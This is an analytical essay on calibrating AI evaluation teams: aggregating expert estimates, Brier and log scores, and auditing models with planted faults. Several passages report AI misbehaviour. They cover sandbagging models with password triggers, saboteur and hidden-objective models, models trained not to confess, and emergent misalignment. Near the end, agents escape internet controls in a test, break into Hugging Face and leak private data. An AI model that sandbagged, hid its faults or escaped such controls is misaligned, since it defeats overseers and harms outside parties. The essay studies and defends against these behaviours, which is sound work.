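The trial is a good reason to distrust the productivity estimates in the Opus 4.6 survey, which ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range must reflect differences in people's work, but Anthropic couldn't know how much without timing any tasks. The trial is weaker evidence about the survey's main question, whether the model could do someone's job, because that is a different judgment from how fast a person has worked. The developers in the trial also overrated AI, which is the opposite of the error METR worried about. Staff who did the same would raise false alarms about automation. The trial therefore shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but not that the survey made Opus 4.6 look safer than it was.

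A developer could correct its staff's estimates by timing a random sample of their tasks with and without AI. If people who report doubling their speed turn out to be 40% faster, the developer can discount later reports by a similar amount, at least until the tools change.

### Collecting opinions that someone can check

Simple rules usually match or beat expert judgment, but nobody can fit a rule to past outcomes when no known model has crossed the threshold. An evaluation team can still use a rule to combine its experts' judgments.

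Each assessor should answer the same precisely worded question with a percentage, alone and before any discussion. Averaging their answers helps much less if everyone has just heard the head of research give an opinion. Assessors should also note how long they have used the model and with what tools. METR recommends using more neutral wording and a larger sample, and allowing any percentage as an answer or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)".

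Assessors should then score each piece of evidence separately. METR's reviews, for example, use separate columns to rate the reasoning behind each claim, the information provided and METR's agreement with the claim. METR could therefore record that it agreed with Anthropic about the risk but found significant problems in the reasoning. A single overall score would have hidden one or the other. For a new model, assessors could give separate scores to its test results, the failures staff have seen in daily use, measured productivity and the pace of recent progress.

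In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if it turned out differently. A team can test how much a piece of evidence matters by giving some assessors the full file and others a copy without it. If both groups give similar estimates, that evidence probably mattered less than the team thought.

#### Choosing the combining rule

Suppose five assessors put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9.6%. A developer that adds safeguards whenever the chance is above 8% would add them if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

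An 8% rule could come from comparing costs. If the safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $12.5 million of harm from a model that has crossed the threshold, they are worth paying for when the chance that the model has crossed it is above 1 in 12.5, or 8%.

The mean is the better choice if any one of the five assessors could be right and there is no reason to favor one over another. It takes account of the assessor at 30%, who may have noticed something the others missed. But it also gives that person a lot of influence, since an answer of 20% instead of 30% would have lowered the mean to 7.6% and reversed the decision. The median is safer if extreme answers usually come from misunderstandings.

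Anthropic found that some respondents asked about Opus 4.6 had been thinking of a different threshold. But someone who knew the tools well might also have had good reason to give a high number, because experimental software more than doubled the model's score on one test. Weighting assessors by how well they answer test questions is another option.

No rule for combining survey answers is perfect, so it is important to choose one before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, people can always find a respectable argument for using the median if they want to release the model, or the mean if they don't.

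If the developer had used Anthropic's survey question, it would not have faced this choice. All five assessors would have ticked the box for less than 50%, and the developer would have reported that none of them believed the model had crossed the threshold.

#### Finding out why assessors disagree

The highest estimate in the example is 30 times the lowest, and the team should find out why before it relies on any average. If the assessors understood the threshold differently, the team should clarify the question and have everyone answer again. If one assessor has seen a demonstration that the others haven't, everyone should see it. If they agree about the question and the facts but weigh the evidence differently, the decision-makers should see the whole range of estimates.

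This kind of audit has to include the people who gave low estimates, because an assessor who answered 1% may have misread the question just as easily as one who answered 30%. The team should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones so that later readers can see who changed their estimate and in which direction.

#### Recording overrides

Sometimes a team will have good reason to depart from the rule. It should then record what the rule implied, what it decided instead, who made the decision and why, and what later evidence would show that the decision was wrong. Two of Anthropic's decisions could have gone into such a log:

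| | Opus 4.6 survey, February 2026 | Misalignment rating, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 of 16 gave worrying answers | The arguments probably still supported "very low" |
| Final result | 0 of 16 | "Low" |
| Reason given | Respondents meant another threshold or changed their minds | Recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty |
| Possible later check | Do the same staff give similar answers after three more months with the model? | Do similar incidents continue? |

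In both cases Anthropic used judgment to change an initial result, once toward lower risk and once toward higher. Neither change was strictly an override, because Anthropic had no fixed rule to depart from. A log with a line for each changed answer would also have shown that one respondent never directly answered the question.

A log of overrides is useful even if nobody learns whether the models were dangerous. If 11 of a team's 12 overrides favored release, someone should check whether the rule is too strict or the team is finding excuses.

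### Gaming the rules

People who know that safeguards start at 8% can skew their answers, and a developer can choose assessors it expects to give low estimates. The mean is particularly easy to manipulate. If the assessor who believes 10% writes 100% to trigger the safeguards, the mean jumps to 27.6% while the median stays at 5%. But three of the five assessors could still agree to keep the median low.

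A developer can also change the rule. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act if a model seems clearly dangerous without crossing one. Anthropic's change to its automated-research threshold may well have been an improvement, because the feared feedback loop depends on the pace of progress rather than on whether a model can do a junior employee's job. But when a developer changes a threshold just as models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is an improvement or merely convenient for the developer.

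These are good reasons to design rules carefully, but unstructured judgment is open to the same pressures and leaves less evidence of them. A person who wants to release a model can word a survey suggestively, choose whom to follow up with, or come to a favorable overall view. With a rule, the developer has to do something visible, such as changing the threshold. The temptation to do that would be much weaker if a new threshold applied only to later models and the current model were still judged by the old one.

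### When judgment is all there is

A harder objection is that experts have only their judgment to go on when a kind of risk is new, so a rule only makes their guesses look precise. Combining five poor estimates can't produce a good one, and a committee may trust a figure of 9.6% more than it should. The procedure is meant only to show how much the experts disagree, stop the team from choosing a method after seeing the answers, and leave a record for others to check.

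Experts also notice things that tests miss. Anthropic supported its verdict on Mythos Preview with examples from everyday work. In one, the model had finished optimizing some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. A competent researcher would know that this proves nothing. Automated test scores would not have revealed the problem, and a rule that ignored such observations would be worse.

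But Anthropic found these examples by searching reports of problems, so they show that the failures happen but not how often. New researchers make foolish mistakes too. A fairer comparison would give the model and some recent hires a random sample of real tasks, then have graders judge the work without knowing who did it. The graders would still be using judgment, but they could base it on the work in front of them. This would produce failure rates for both the model and the people it might replace.

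## Measuring an evaluation team's calibration

An evaluation team can find out how far to trust its own confidence by writing down predictions with probabilities and checking how many come true. It can start at its next release, without better tests. The scoring takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but writing predictions that could clearly turn out wrong, and collecting enough of them, is harder.

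### What to do at the next release

The team starts by turning its conclusions into claims that somebody can settle later. "The model resists jailbreaks" isn't one, because people could still argue about it after almost any outcome. A usable claim states what will happen, by when, and how somebody will measure it. These are three invented examples, with the chance that each forecaster gives the claim:

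| Claim | Team | Naive baseline | Outside forecaster | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will publish a universal jailbreak within 90 days of release | 30% | 67% (it happened after four of the last six releases) | 55% | Two named security researchers |
| The new model will invent facts more often in real use than the old one | 25% | 50% | 40% | The company's data auditor |
| Doubling the computing budget will raise the cyber score by over 5 points | 10% | 33% (two of the last six models) | 30% | A second test team |

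Each team member makes forecasts alone, and the team combines them by a rule it chose beforehand. It then seals the forecasts so that nobody can change them once results come in. The team can register them publicly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, or give a dated copy to someone outside the company. If the claims are confidential, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will no longer match the file if anyone edits it.

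The people who decide the outcomes shouldn't have made any of the forecasts. Even careful wording leaves unclear cases, as NIST's annotators found when deciding what counts as spoiling a TV show. The judges need a rule for these cases, such as dropping the claim for every forecaster, and they should report how many claims they dropped. Otherwise, technicalities could remove a team's worst forecasts from its score.

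A naive baseline is a forecast that requires no expertise, and the right one depends on the claim. For an incident, it can be how often similar incidents followed earlier releases. For a behavior, it can be the previous model's rate, which on average was at least as accurate as OpenAI's simulations. For test scores, the baseline can be surprisingly strong. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that predicts a model's missing scores from its other scores and those of other models. When researchers hid half of each model's scores, the program's typical error was 7.6% for the median model. A team that predicts its new model's scores to within 8% may therefore have shown no special insight, since the program can do about as well.

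The outside forecaster gets the same claims and background as the team but doesn't see the team's answers. The forecaster could be a superforecaster, an evaluator from another company or an AI system.

### Predicting tests the team hasn't seen

Real-world outcomes can take months to arrive. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes a quicker check, which he calls a prediction evaluation. A team sees the results of some tests and predicts the results of others.

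Chan's main example is a regulator that must approve a model before release. The developer submits the model and its own test results. The regulator then builds new tests of the same kind of task, with a wider variety of inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. Working in a monitored setting where it can't run the new tests, the developer predicts yes or no whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator compares these predictions with what the model does. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

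The new tests can differ from the old ones in other ways too, such as by giving the model web search or covering a different set of chemical weapons. Chan reasons that a developer who can't predict further tests probably can't predict real use either. But a team could become very good at predicting similar laboratory tests and still be wrong about what happens with users.

Chan questions whether predicting test results is worthwhile. A developer who is unsure how far its results carry over could instead run a wider range of tests. If those also went well, it might be justified in thinking the model safe even if some of the details had surprised it. This is a good objection to building special tests just to have something to predict. It is much weaker when the team was going to run the tests anyway, since writing down predictions first takes perhaps an afternoon. More tests also can't cover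 everything users will do, and a team that was repeatedly surprised by its last 20 tests has reason to doubt its expectations about the ones it never ran.

He also worries that accuracy may not vary enough to be worth measuring, since one bad result adds little if everyone predicts badly. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers some evidence from a similar exercise that used a formula instead of a team. The researchers used the formula to predict how often models would misbehave outside the subject of their training from how often they did so inside it, and tested it on models they had held out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the held-out model's average, 72 of 90 tests scored above 0.5. But for unsafe responses, seven of 50 scored below zero. Some models were therefore much harder to predict than others, at least for this formula. Very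 low scores partly reflect cases where the rates barely varied, which makes the average hard to beat.

Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. That is a better standard than 50% accuracy, because if most of the answers are no, anyone can beat 50% by always answering no.

### The Brier score and the log score

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950:

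*Brier score* = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score splits into three parts:

*Brier score* = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the team groups its forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the base rate, *b*, which is how often events happened overall. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is *b* × (1 − *b*), which measures how unpredictable the set of questions is and doesn't depend on the forecasts.

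In the earlier example, two of 20 models cause an incident. Ana gives every model a 10% chance of causing one. Ben gives a 50% chance to four models, including both harmful ones, and 0% to the rest. A third forecaster, Carla, picks the same four as Ben but gives them 90%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
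| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Carla | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.082 |

Carla is badly overconfident, but she still scores better than Ana. Her total score alone doesn't show that she tells the models apart as well as Ben does.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a real case much like Carla's in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would make it more prone to a fault such as flattery. The answer was yes for about 22% of the test questions. Their best forecaster had an AI model rate the data, then used a simple fitted formula to combine the ratings with base rates and the earlier behavior of the model being trained. Given one case where the model became more prone to the fault and one where it didn't, the forecaster had an 80% chance of rating the first as riskier. Its Brier score was 0.134.

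The researchers then gave the same information to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it weigh the facts itself. It ranked the cases by risk nearly as well (78.5%), but its probabilities were less accurate than simply predicting the 22% base rate every time. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with about 0.17 for the base rate (lower is better).

The main alternative is the log score, which is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is again better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69.

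The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a team says 0.1%. On average, the team's Brier score will be less than 1% worse than if it had said 1%, but its log score will be about 25% worse. The log score is therefore more useful for safety claims, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% can decide whether a model is released. However, if even one event that someone called impossible happens, the average log score becomes infinite. A team can avoid this by forbidding forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, and it makes sense to report both scores.

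### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a team makes 40 forecasts with 90% confidence and 30 come true. The team is right 75% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Its Brier score is (30 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 40 = 0.21. If it had said 75% every time, it would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the calibration error, which equals 0.15 squared.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each forecast really had a 90% chance of coming true, 30 or fewer of the 40 would do so only about 0.5% of the time. But if the team had made ten forecasts and eight had come true, bad luck could easily explain the result, because 8 or fewer would come true about 26% of the time.

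Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. Suppose the team always says 90%, and we call it overconfident only if luck would produce such a bad record less than one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of catching the problem, we need roughly:

| How often the team is really right | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 40 |
| 80% | 80 |
| 85% | 250 |

A developer that releases four models a year and makes 20 forecasts for each would have 80 forecasts after a year, which is enough to detect an error of 10 points but not an error of 5 points.

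A team will usually give different probabilities to different claims, but it can add them up and compare the total with the number of claims that came true. If it makes 20 forecasts at 60%, 20 at 80% and 20 at 95%, it should expect 12 + 16 + 19 = 47 to come true. This uses all the data at once, but overconfidence at 95% could cancel out underconfidence at 60%. The team should therefore check each level separately once it has enough forecasts.

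#### Forecasts that fail together

All these figures assume that the forecasts are independent. But ten claims about what a model can't do in biology might all depend on whether the team's elicitation was good enough, and if it wasn't, most of them could be wrong. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 probably weren't independent, since all nine of the large errors were in the same direction.

Suppose the 40 forecasts at 90% come in eight groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes in the same group. A standard formula for clustered data reduces the effective number:

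*effective number* = 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 13

With 13 independent forecasts, a record of 75% or worse would happen by luck about 3% of the time, not 0.5%. That is still evidence of overconfidence, but much weaker. The same correction applies to good records, so getting 36 of 40 right is weaker evidence of good calibration than it would be if all 40 forecasts were independent.

Chen and colleagues' questions have this problem on a larger scale. Their test set contains 426 cases but only five models, and the training data affected the outcome more than the choice of model or fault did. Cases that share a dataset tend to have similar outcomes, so the test set provides less evidence than 426 independent cases would.

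A team can reduce the problem by writing, next to each claim, the mistake most likely to make it fail. If the same mistake appears next to 15 claims, the team has closer to one forecast than 15 and should look for claims about other matters.

### Easy questions and cautious answers

A team can get an excellent score by choosing easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect record is unimpressive. An evaluation team could similarly predict, for every release, that the model will refuse the most obvious harmful requests. The team would be right and well calibrated, but it would learn nothing about how well it judges difficult cases. Because of the hard-easy effect, a team that is underconfident on easy questions could even be overconfident on hard ones.

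Comparing the team with the baseline helps because the baseline also does well on easy questions. The most informative claims are those where the two disagree. In the invented table, for example, the team gives a jailbreak a 30% chance, while the baseline is 67%. If the team is usually closer to the truth when the two differ by 20 points or more, its expertise is improving its estimates. If it is usually further away, it should stay closer to the baseline. Having someone outside the team write half the claims also helps.

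Forecasters get the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 70%. They expect 0.25, which is worse, if they say 50% to be cautious or 90% to sound confident.

This stops working if the scoring penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other. Chan points out that a regulator might want to penalize a developer more for underestimating a model's abilities, since that mistake can do more damage, and that developers would respond by overestimating them. If a regulator weighted the error ten times as heavily whenever a dangerous event happened, a developer who believed the chance of the event was 10% would get the best expected weighted Brier score by reporting 53%.

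Chan suggests that the regulator could also grade the developer's reasoning, or penalize consistent overestimation across many rounds. It would be simpler to score both kinds of error equally and put the extra caution into the release rule, for example by requiring safeguards at 5% instead of 20%.

A team can also hedge by choosing which claims to make. If managers treat every miss as a failure, people will stop making claims they could get wrong. A team that is never wrong when it says it is 90% confident is underconfident, and its managers should find that almost as worrying as too many misses.

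### How well researchers predict safety experiments

There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated evaluation teams are, and the best-known example concerns a single result. In 2025, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to deceive people, give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had it. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), Evans, who worked on the study, says that people in this "little survey" did not expect the result. He also doesn't know of any theory that had predicted it.

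Hiding the result helped guard against hindsight bias. But a survey like this can't show that researchers are poor forecasters in general, because the team asked about a finding that had already surprised them. Researchers have less reason to run such a survey when an experiment goes as planned. Without probabilities, the survey also can't show overconfidence. Someone who gave emergent misalignment a 15% chance didn't expect it, but may still have been well calibrated.

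Whether a forecast proves right can depend heavily on its wording. The original study highlighted eight questions that its researchers had picked afterward for "showcasing interesting behavior", and the model gave misaligned answers to these 20% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had registered in advance. A forecast that "more than 10% of answers will be misaligned" would have been right on the first set and wrong on the second.

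Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts and found the effect again in GPT-4o, the main model in the original study. They also trained 12 open models twice each, with different random starting points. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. A forecaster who was surprised in 2025 and then concluded that insecure code would corrupt any model would have first underestimated the effect and then overestimated how widely it occurs. Evans says the original team also found much weaker effects in weaker models, which was some warning against that conclusion.

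For the three models that became misaligned only once, a forecast could have been right or wrong depending on which run the judge looked at. A claim about a training experiment should therefore state the number of runs as well as the questions and the grader. Even then, the first result may be corrected later. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after seeing just a few good examples, but this was largely a side effect of differences in response length in the training data. A judge who had settled a forecast on the first result would have got it wrong, so it makes sense to allow a few months for corrections. A single headline rate can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate on the original eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

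#### Lessons from social science

Social scientists have a much better record of predictions to study. When teams set out to repeat published experiments, other researchers have bet on which findings would hold up, producing forecasts for whole batches of studies rather than one surprising result. In Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues' *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), the betting prices pointed to the right outcome for 65.5% of 55 studies. With two later projects included, they were right for 76 of 104, or 73%.

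That is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin. Always predicting failure would have been right for 57% of the 131 studies that Altmejd and colleagues used to build a statistical model of replication. The model was right about 70% of the time, and 71% of the time on new studies for which they had registered its predictions beforehand. It used basic facts, such as the number of participants, the size of the original effect and whether the finding involved one variable or an interaction between two. The formula did about as well as the experts, as in many of the comparisons that followed Meehl's, although samples of 55 or 104 are too small to establish a difference of a few points.

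Nobody could have predicted the replication results with close to 100% accuracy. Even if an effect is real, a repeat experiment with a 90% chance of detecting it will miss it one time in ten. Altmejd and colleagues think the best achievable accuracy is probably below 90%. AI evaluators face the same limit. If a test gives a different verdict in one of every ten reruns, no one should be 99% sure of the next verdict, however well they understand the model.

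These figures are for the combined bets of many scientists, so they can't be applied to a small team working alone. They also measure accuracy more than calibration. But they suggest it's reasonable to start by expecting evaluators' forecasts of new experiments to be informative, though a simple rule may be just as informative. Such a rule might be based on how many prompts a study used, how many times its researchers trained the model, and whether they chose the questions before seeing the answers.

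### AI forecasters as an outside check

Human forecasters are expensive to use as a comparison. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), five experts together spent more than 45 minutes on each human prediction about a pair of research ideas. An AI system can forecast every claim on a team's list for very little money, but it is a useful comparison only if its forecasts are good enough.

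Professional forecasters do better than bots on ordinary questions about current events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professionals and the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a lead of 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the lead at 0.26.

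Neither of the 2026 leads is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two groups performed equally well. In spring, the plausible range ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

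The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using different questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself lists the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

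AI systems do less well on the technical questions that matter most to an evaluation team. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the results of machine-learning experiments. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, but all five underestimated large effects. When a result moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of about 1.2.

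Leading models without special help did poorly on the misalignment questions that Chen and colleagues wrote. The best had a 65% chance of rating a case where the fault appeared as riskier than one where it didn't, and others did no better than chance. An AI forecaster that has done well on elections and company earnings could therefore be a weak baseline for questions about how training changes a model, and beating it there may be little evidence of a team's skill. The team should score the AI separately on each kind of claim, as it does its own members.

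In its tournaments, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and an evaluation team should do the same. Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In summer 2026, the top ten bots together trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, but all 274 together trailed by about 12. This suggests that a team should average a few strong systems rather than many mediocre ones.

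A developer may also not want to send unreleased test results to a competitor's model. It could run an open model on its own computers, but the two that Bansal and colleagues tested were much weaker forecasters than the closed ones. Opus 5.5's predictions shared 49% of their variation with the real results, compared with 18% for GLM-5.3 and 13% for Kimi K3. The developer could instead use its own best released model. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about those of other models. That is mildly reassuring, but predicting a successor's faults is a different task. When Chen and colleagues asked models to predict how training would change their own behavior, the answers were slightly worse than chance.

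## Testing confidence about rare and catastrophic outcomes

A team can score its forecasts only if some of the events it forecasts happen. No AI-assisted attack is known to have killed thousands of people, so nobody can check whether an evaluator who puts the chance of one at 1 in 10,000 is well calibrated. Evaluators can instead test themselves on models with planted faults, questions with known answers, and smaller incidents.

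### What a clean record can show

If serious failures happen independently at a rate *p* per conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none are seen. After 1,000 conversations without a serious failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

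A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1 million. A service with a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 of these failures every month. Testers would need 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence.

Even the 3/*n* bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the testers recognize every failure. If their grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The sample also has to resemble real use, which includes attackers who look for the rare conversations in which the model fails.

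Releases provide far fewer trials than conversations do. After 20 major releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one is still about 15% per release. The next model will also be more capable than the last 20, so their record may not apply to it.

People can disagree hugely about the risk of a disaster for a long time if none occurs, as they did with the space shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from roughly 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

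Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That record had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' figure and was almost certain at the managers', so it was nearly useless for deciding who was right. The loss on the 25th flight was much more informative, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% at the engineers' figure and 0.025% at the managers'. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

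### Planted faults

Auditors can find out much sooner how good they are if another group creates the faults they look for. That group trains some models to have hidden faults and mixes them with clean models. The auditors aren't told which models are faulty or what is wrong with them. For each model, they estimate the chance that it has a fault and record what they think the fault is. The group that trained the models knows the answers, so it can score the auditors' accuracy and confidence the same day.

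Some results are encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden goal. Three found it, and the fourth had less access to the model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that found seven of ten planted behaviors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before a release. A person working with an AI auditor caught all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones.

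However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and three successes are a small sample. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

Auditors did much worse when the other side was trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI with five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right.

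Someone guessing by coin flip would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance. But auditors who were really right 90% of the time would do that badly less than once in 2,000 contests, if their errors were independent. The errors weren't fully independent here, because the planted habits caused several of the false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting five from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

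Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it works better for removing deliberate underperformance than for detecting it.

A much larger set of planted faults shows how much the results depend on how the faults are planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool.

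That tool did best on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The auditor found the fault in 87% of runs on the easier of these models. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and most of its benefit disappeared when the researchers had also trained the models more thoroughly not to confess. A developer could therefore report catching the fault in nearly 90% of runs or in well under half, depending on how it made its test models.

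Real faults usually arise by accident, and nobody knows which planted faults they resemble most. Accidental faults could be easier to find, because a model that has developed a plan on its own may include it in its written reasoning. Organizers can also plant only the faults they think of. And auditors who know they are in a contest will look harder than usual. A developer could reduce that last problem by including models with planted faults in its auditors' routine work, without telling them when or how many.

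### Test questions with known answers

Planted faults test whether people can find a problem, but a release committee may also need their estimate of a quantity that nobody can measure yet. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the Classical Model for this purpose in the 1980s. Organizers ask experts the questions they care about, mixed with questions from the same field whose answers they already have. Experts who do well on the questions with known answers get more weight on the others.

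For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Out of 20 answers, a well-calibrated expert would expect one below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. This formula measures how far the real answers depart from that pattern:

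*mismatch* = 2 × *N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

*N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in each of the four ranges, and *p* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). A standard statistical table converts the mismatch into a calibration score, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. Here are two invented experts:

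| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Omar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. To account for this, the method weights each expert by their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if Omar's narrower ranges gave him three times Lena's information score, his weight would be only about 1/1,500 of hers, because half of the answers fell outside ranges that he was 90% sure of.

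Many other experts would share Omar's problem. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. In 32 of those studies, the weighted combination of experts scored better than a plain average. But that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, so it does not meet Meehl's fresh-cases condition.

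For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke repeatedly set the weights using 80% of the known-answer questions, then scored the weighted combination and the plain average on the rest. The weighted combination had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. It scored better because its ranges were much narrower, although they fitted the answers to the remaining questions less well than the plain average's ranges did. A committee that mainly fears overconfidence about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the plain average.

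Researchers have argued for years about how to run such tests. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for the weights. Cooke (2013) discusses this and other attempts in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*. He objects that leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever got it badly wrong, just before the combination has to answer it. This is fair, but holding out several questions at once has a drawback too. If a study has ten known-answer questions and uses eight to set the weights, only two are left for testing, and nobody has established the best way to divide them.

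There is better evidence that some experts are more reliable than others. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) took 49 studies and randomly shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should have varied about as much as the real ones. The real panels varied far more, and the odds against this happening by luck were about a million to one or longer.

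An AI developer could try this with its unpublished results. It might ask its evaluators what share of attacks succeeded in another team's red-team exercise, or how much a model's score rose when testers doubled its computing budget. Hanea and Nane warn in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method is demanding. The larger difficulty is that all these questions concern test results rather than what a terrorist group will attempt.

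### Incidents and near misses

A team can compare its predictions with real incidents, which are closer to catastrophe than test questions. How people interpret a near miss can also reveal overconfidence. On a space shuttle flight before the Challenger disaster, hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seal to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

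AI developers now have near misses of their own. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious one. In July, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased model was mainly responsible, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data to a public page.

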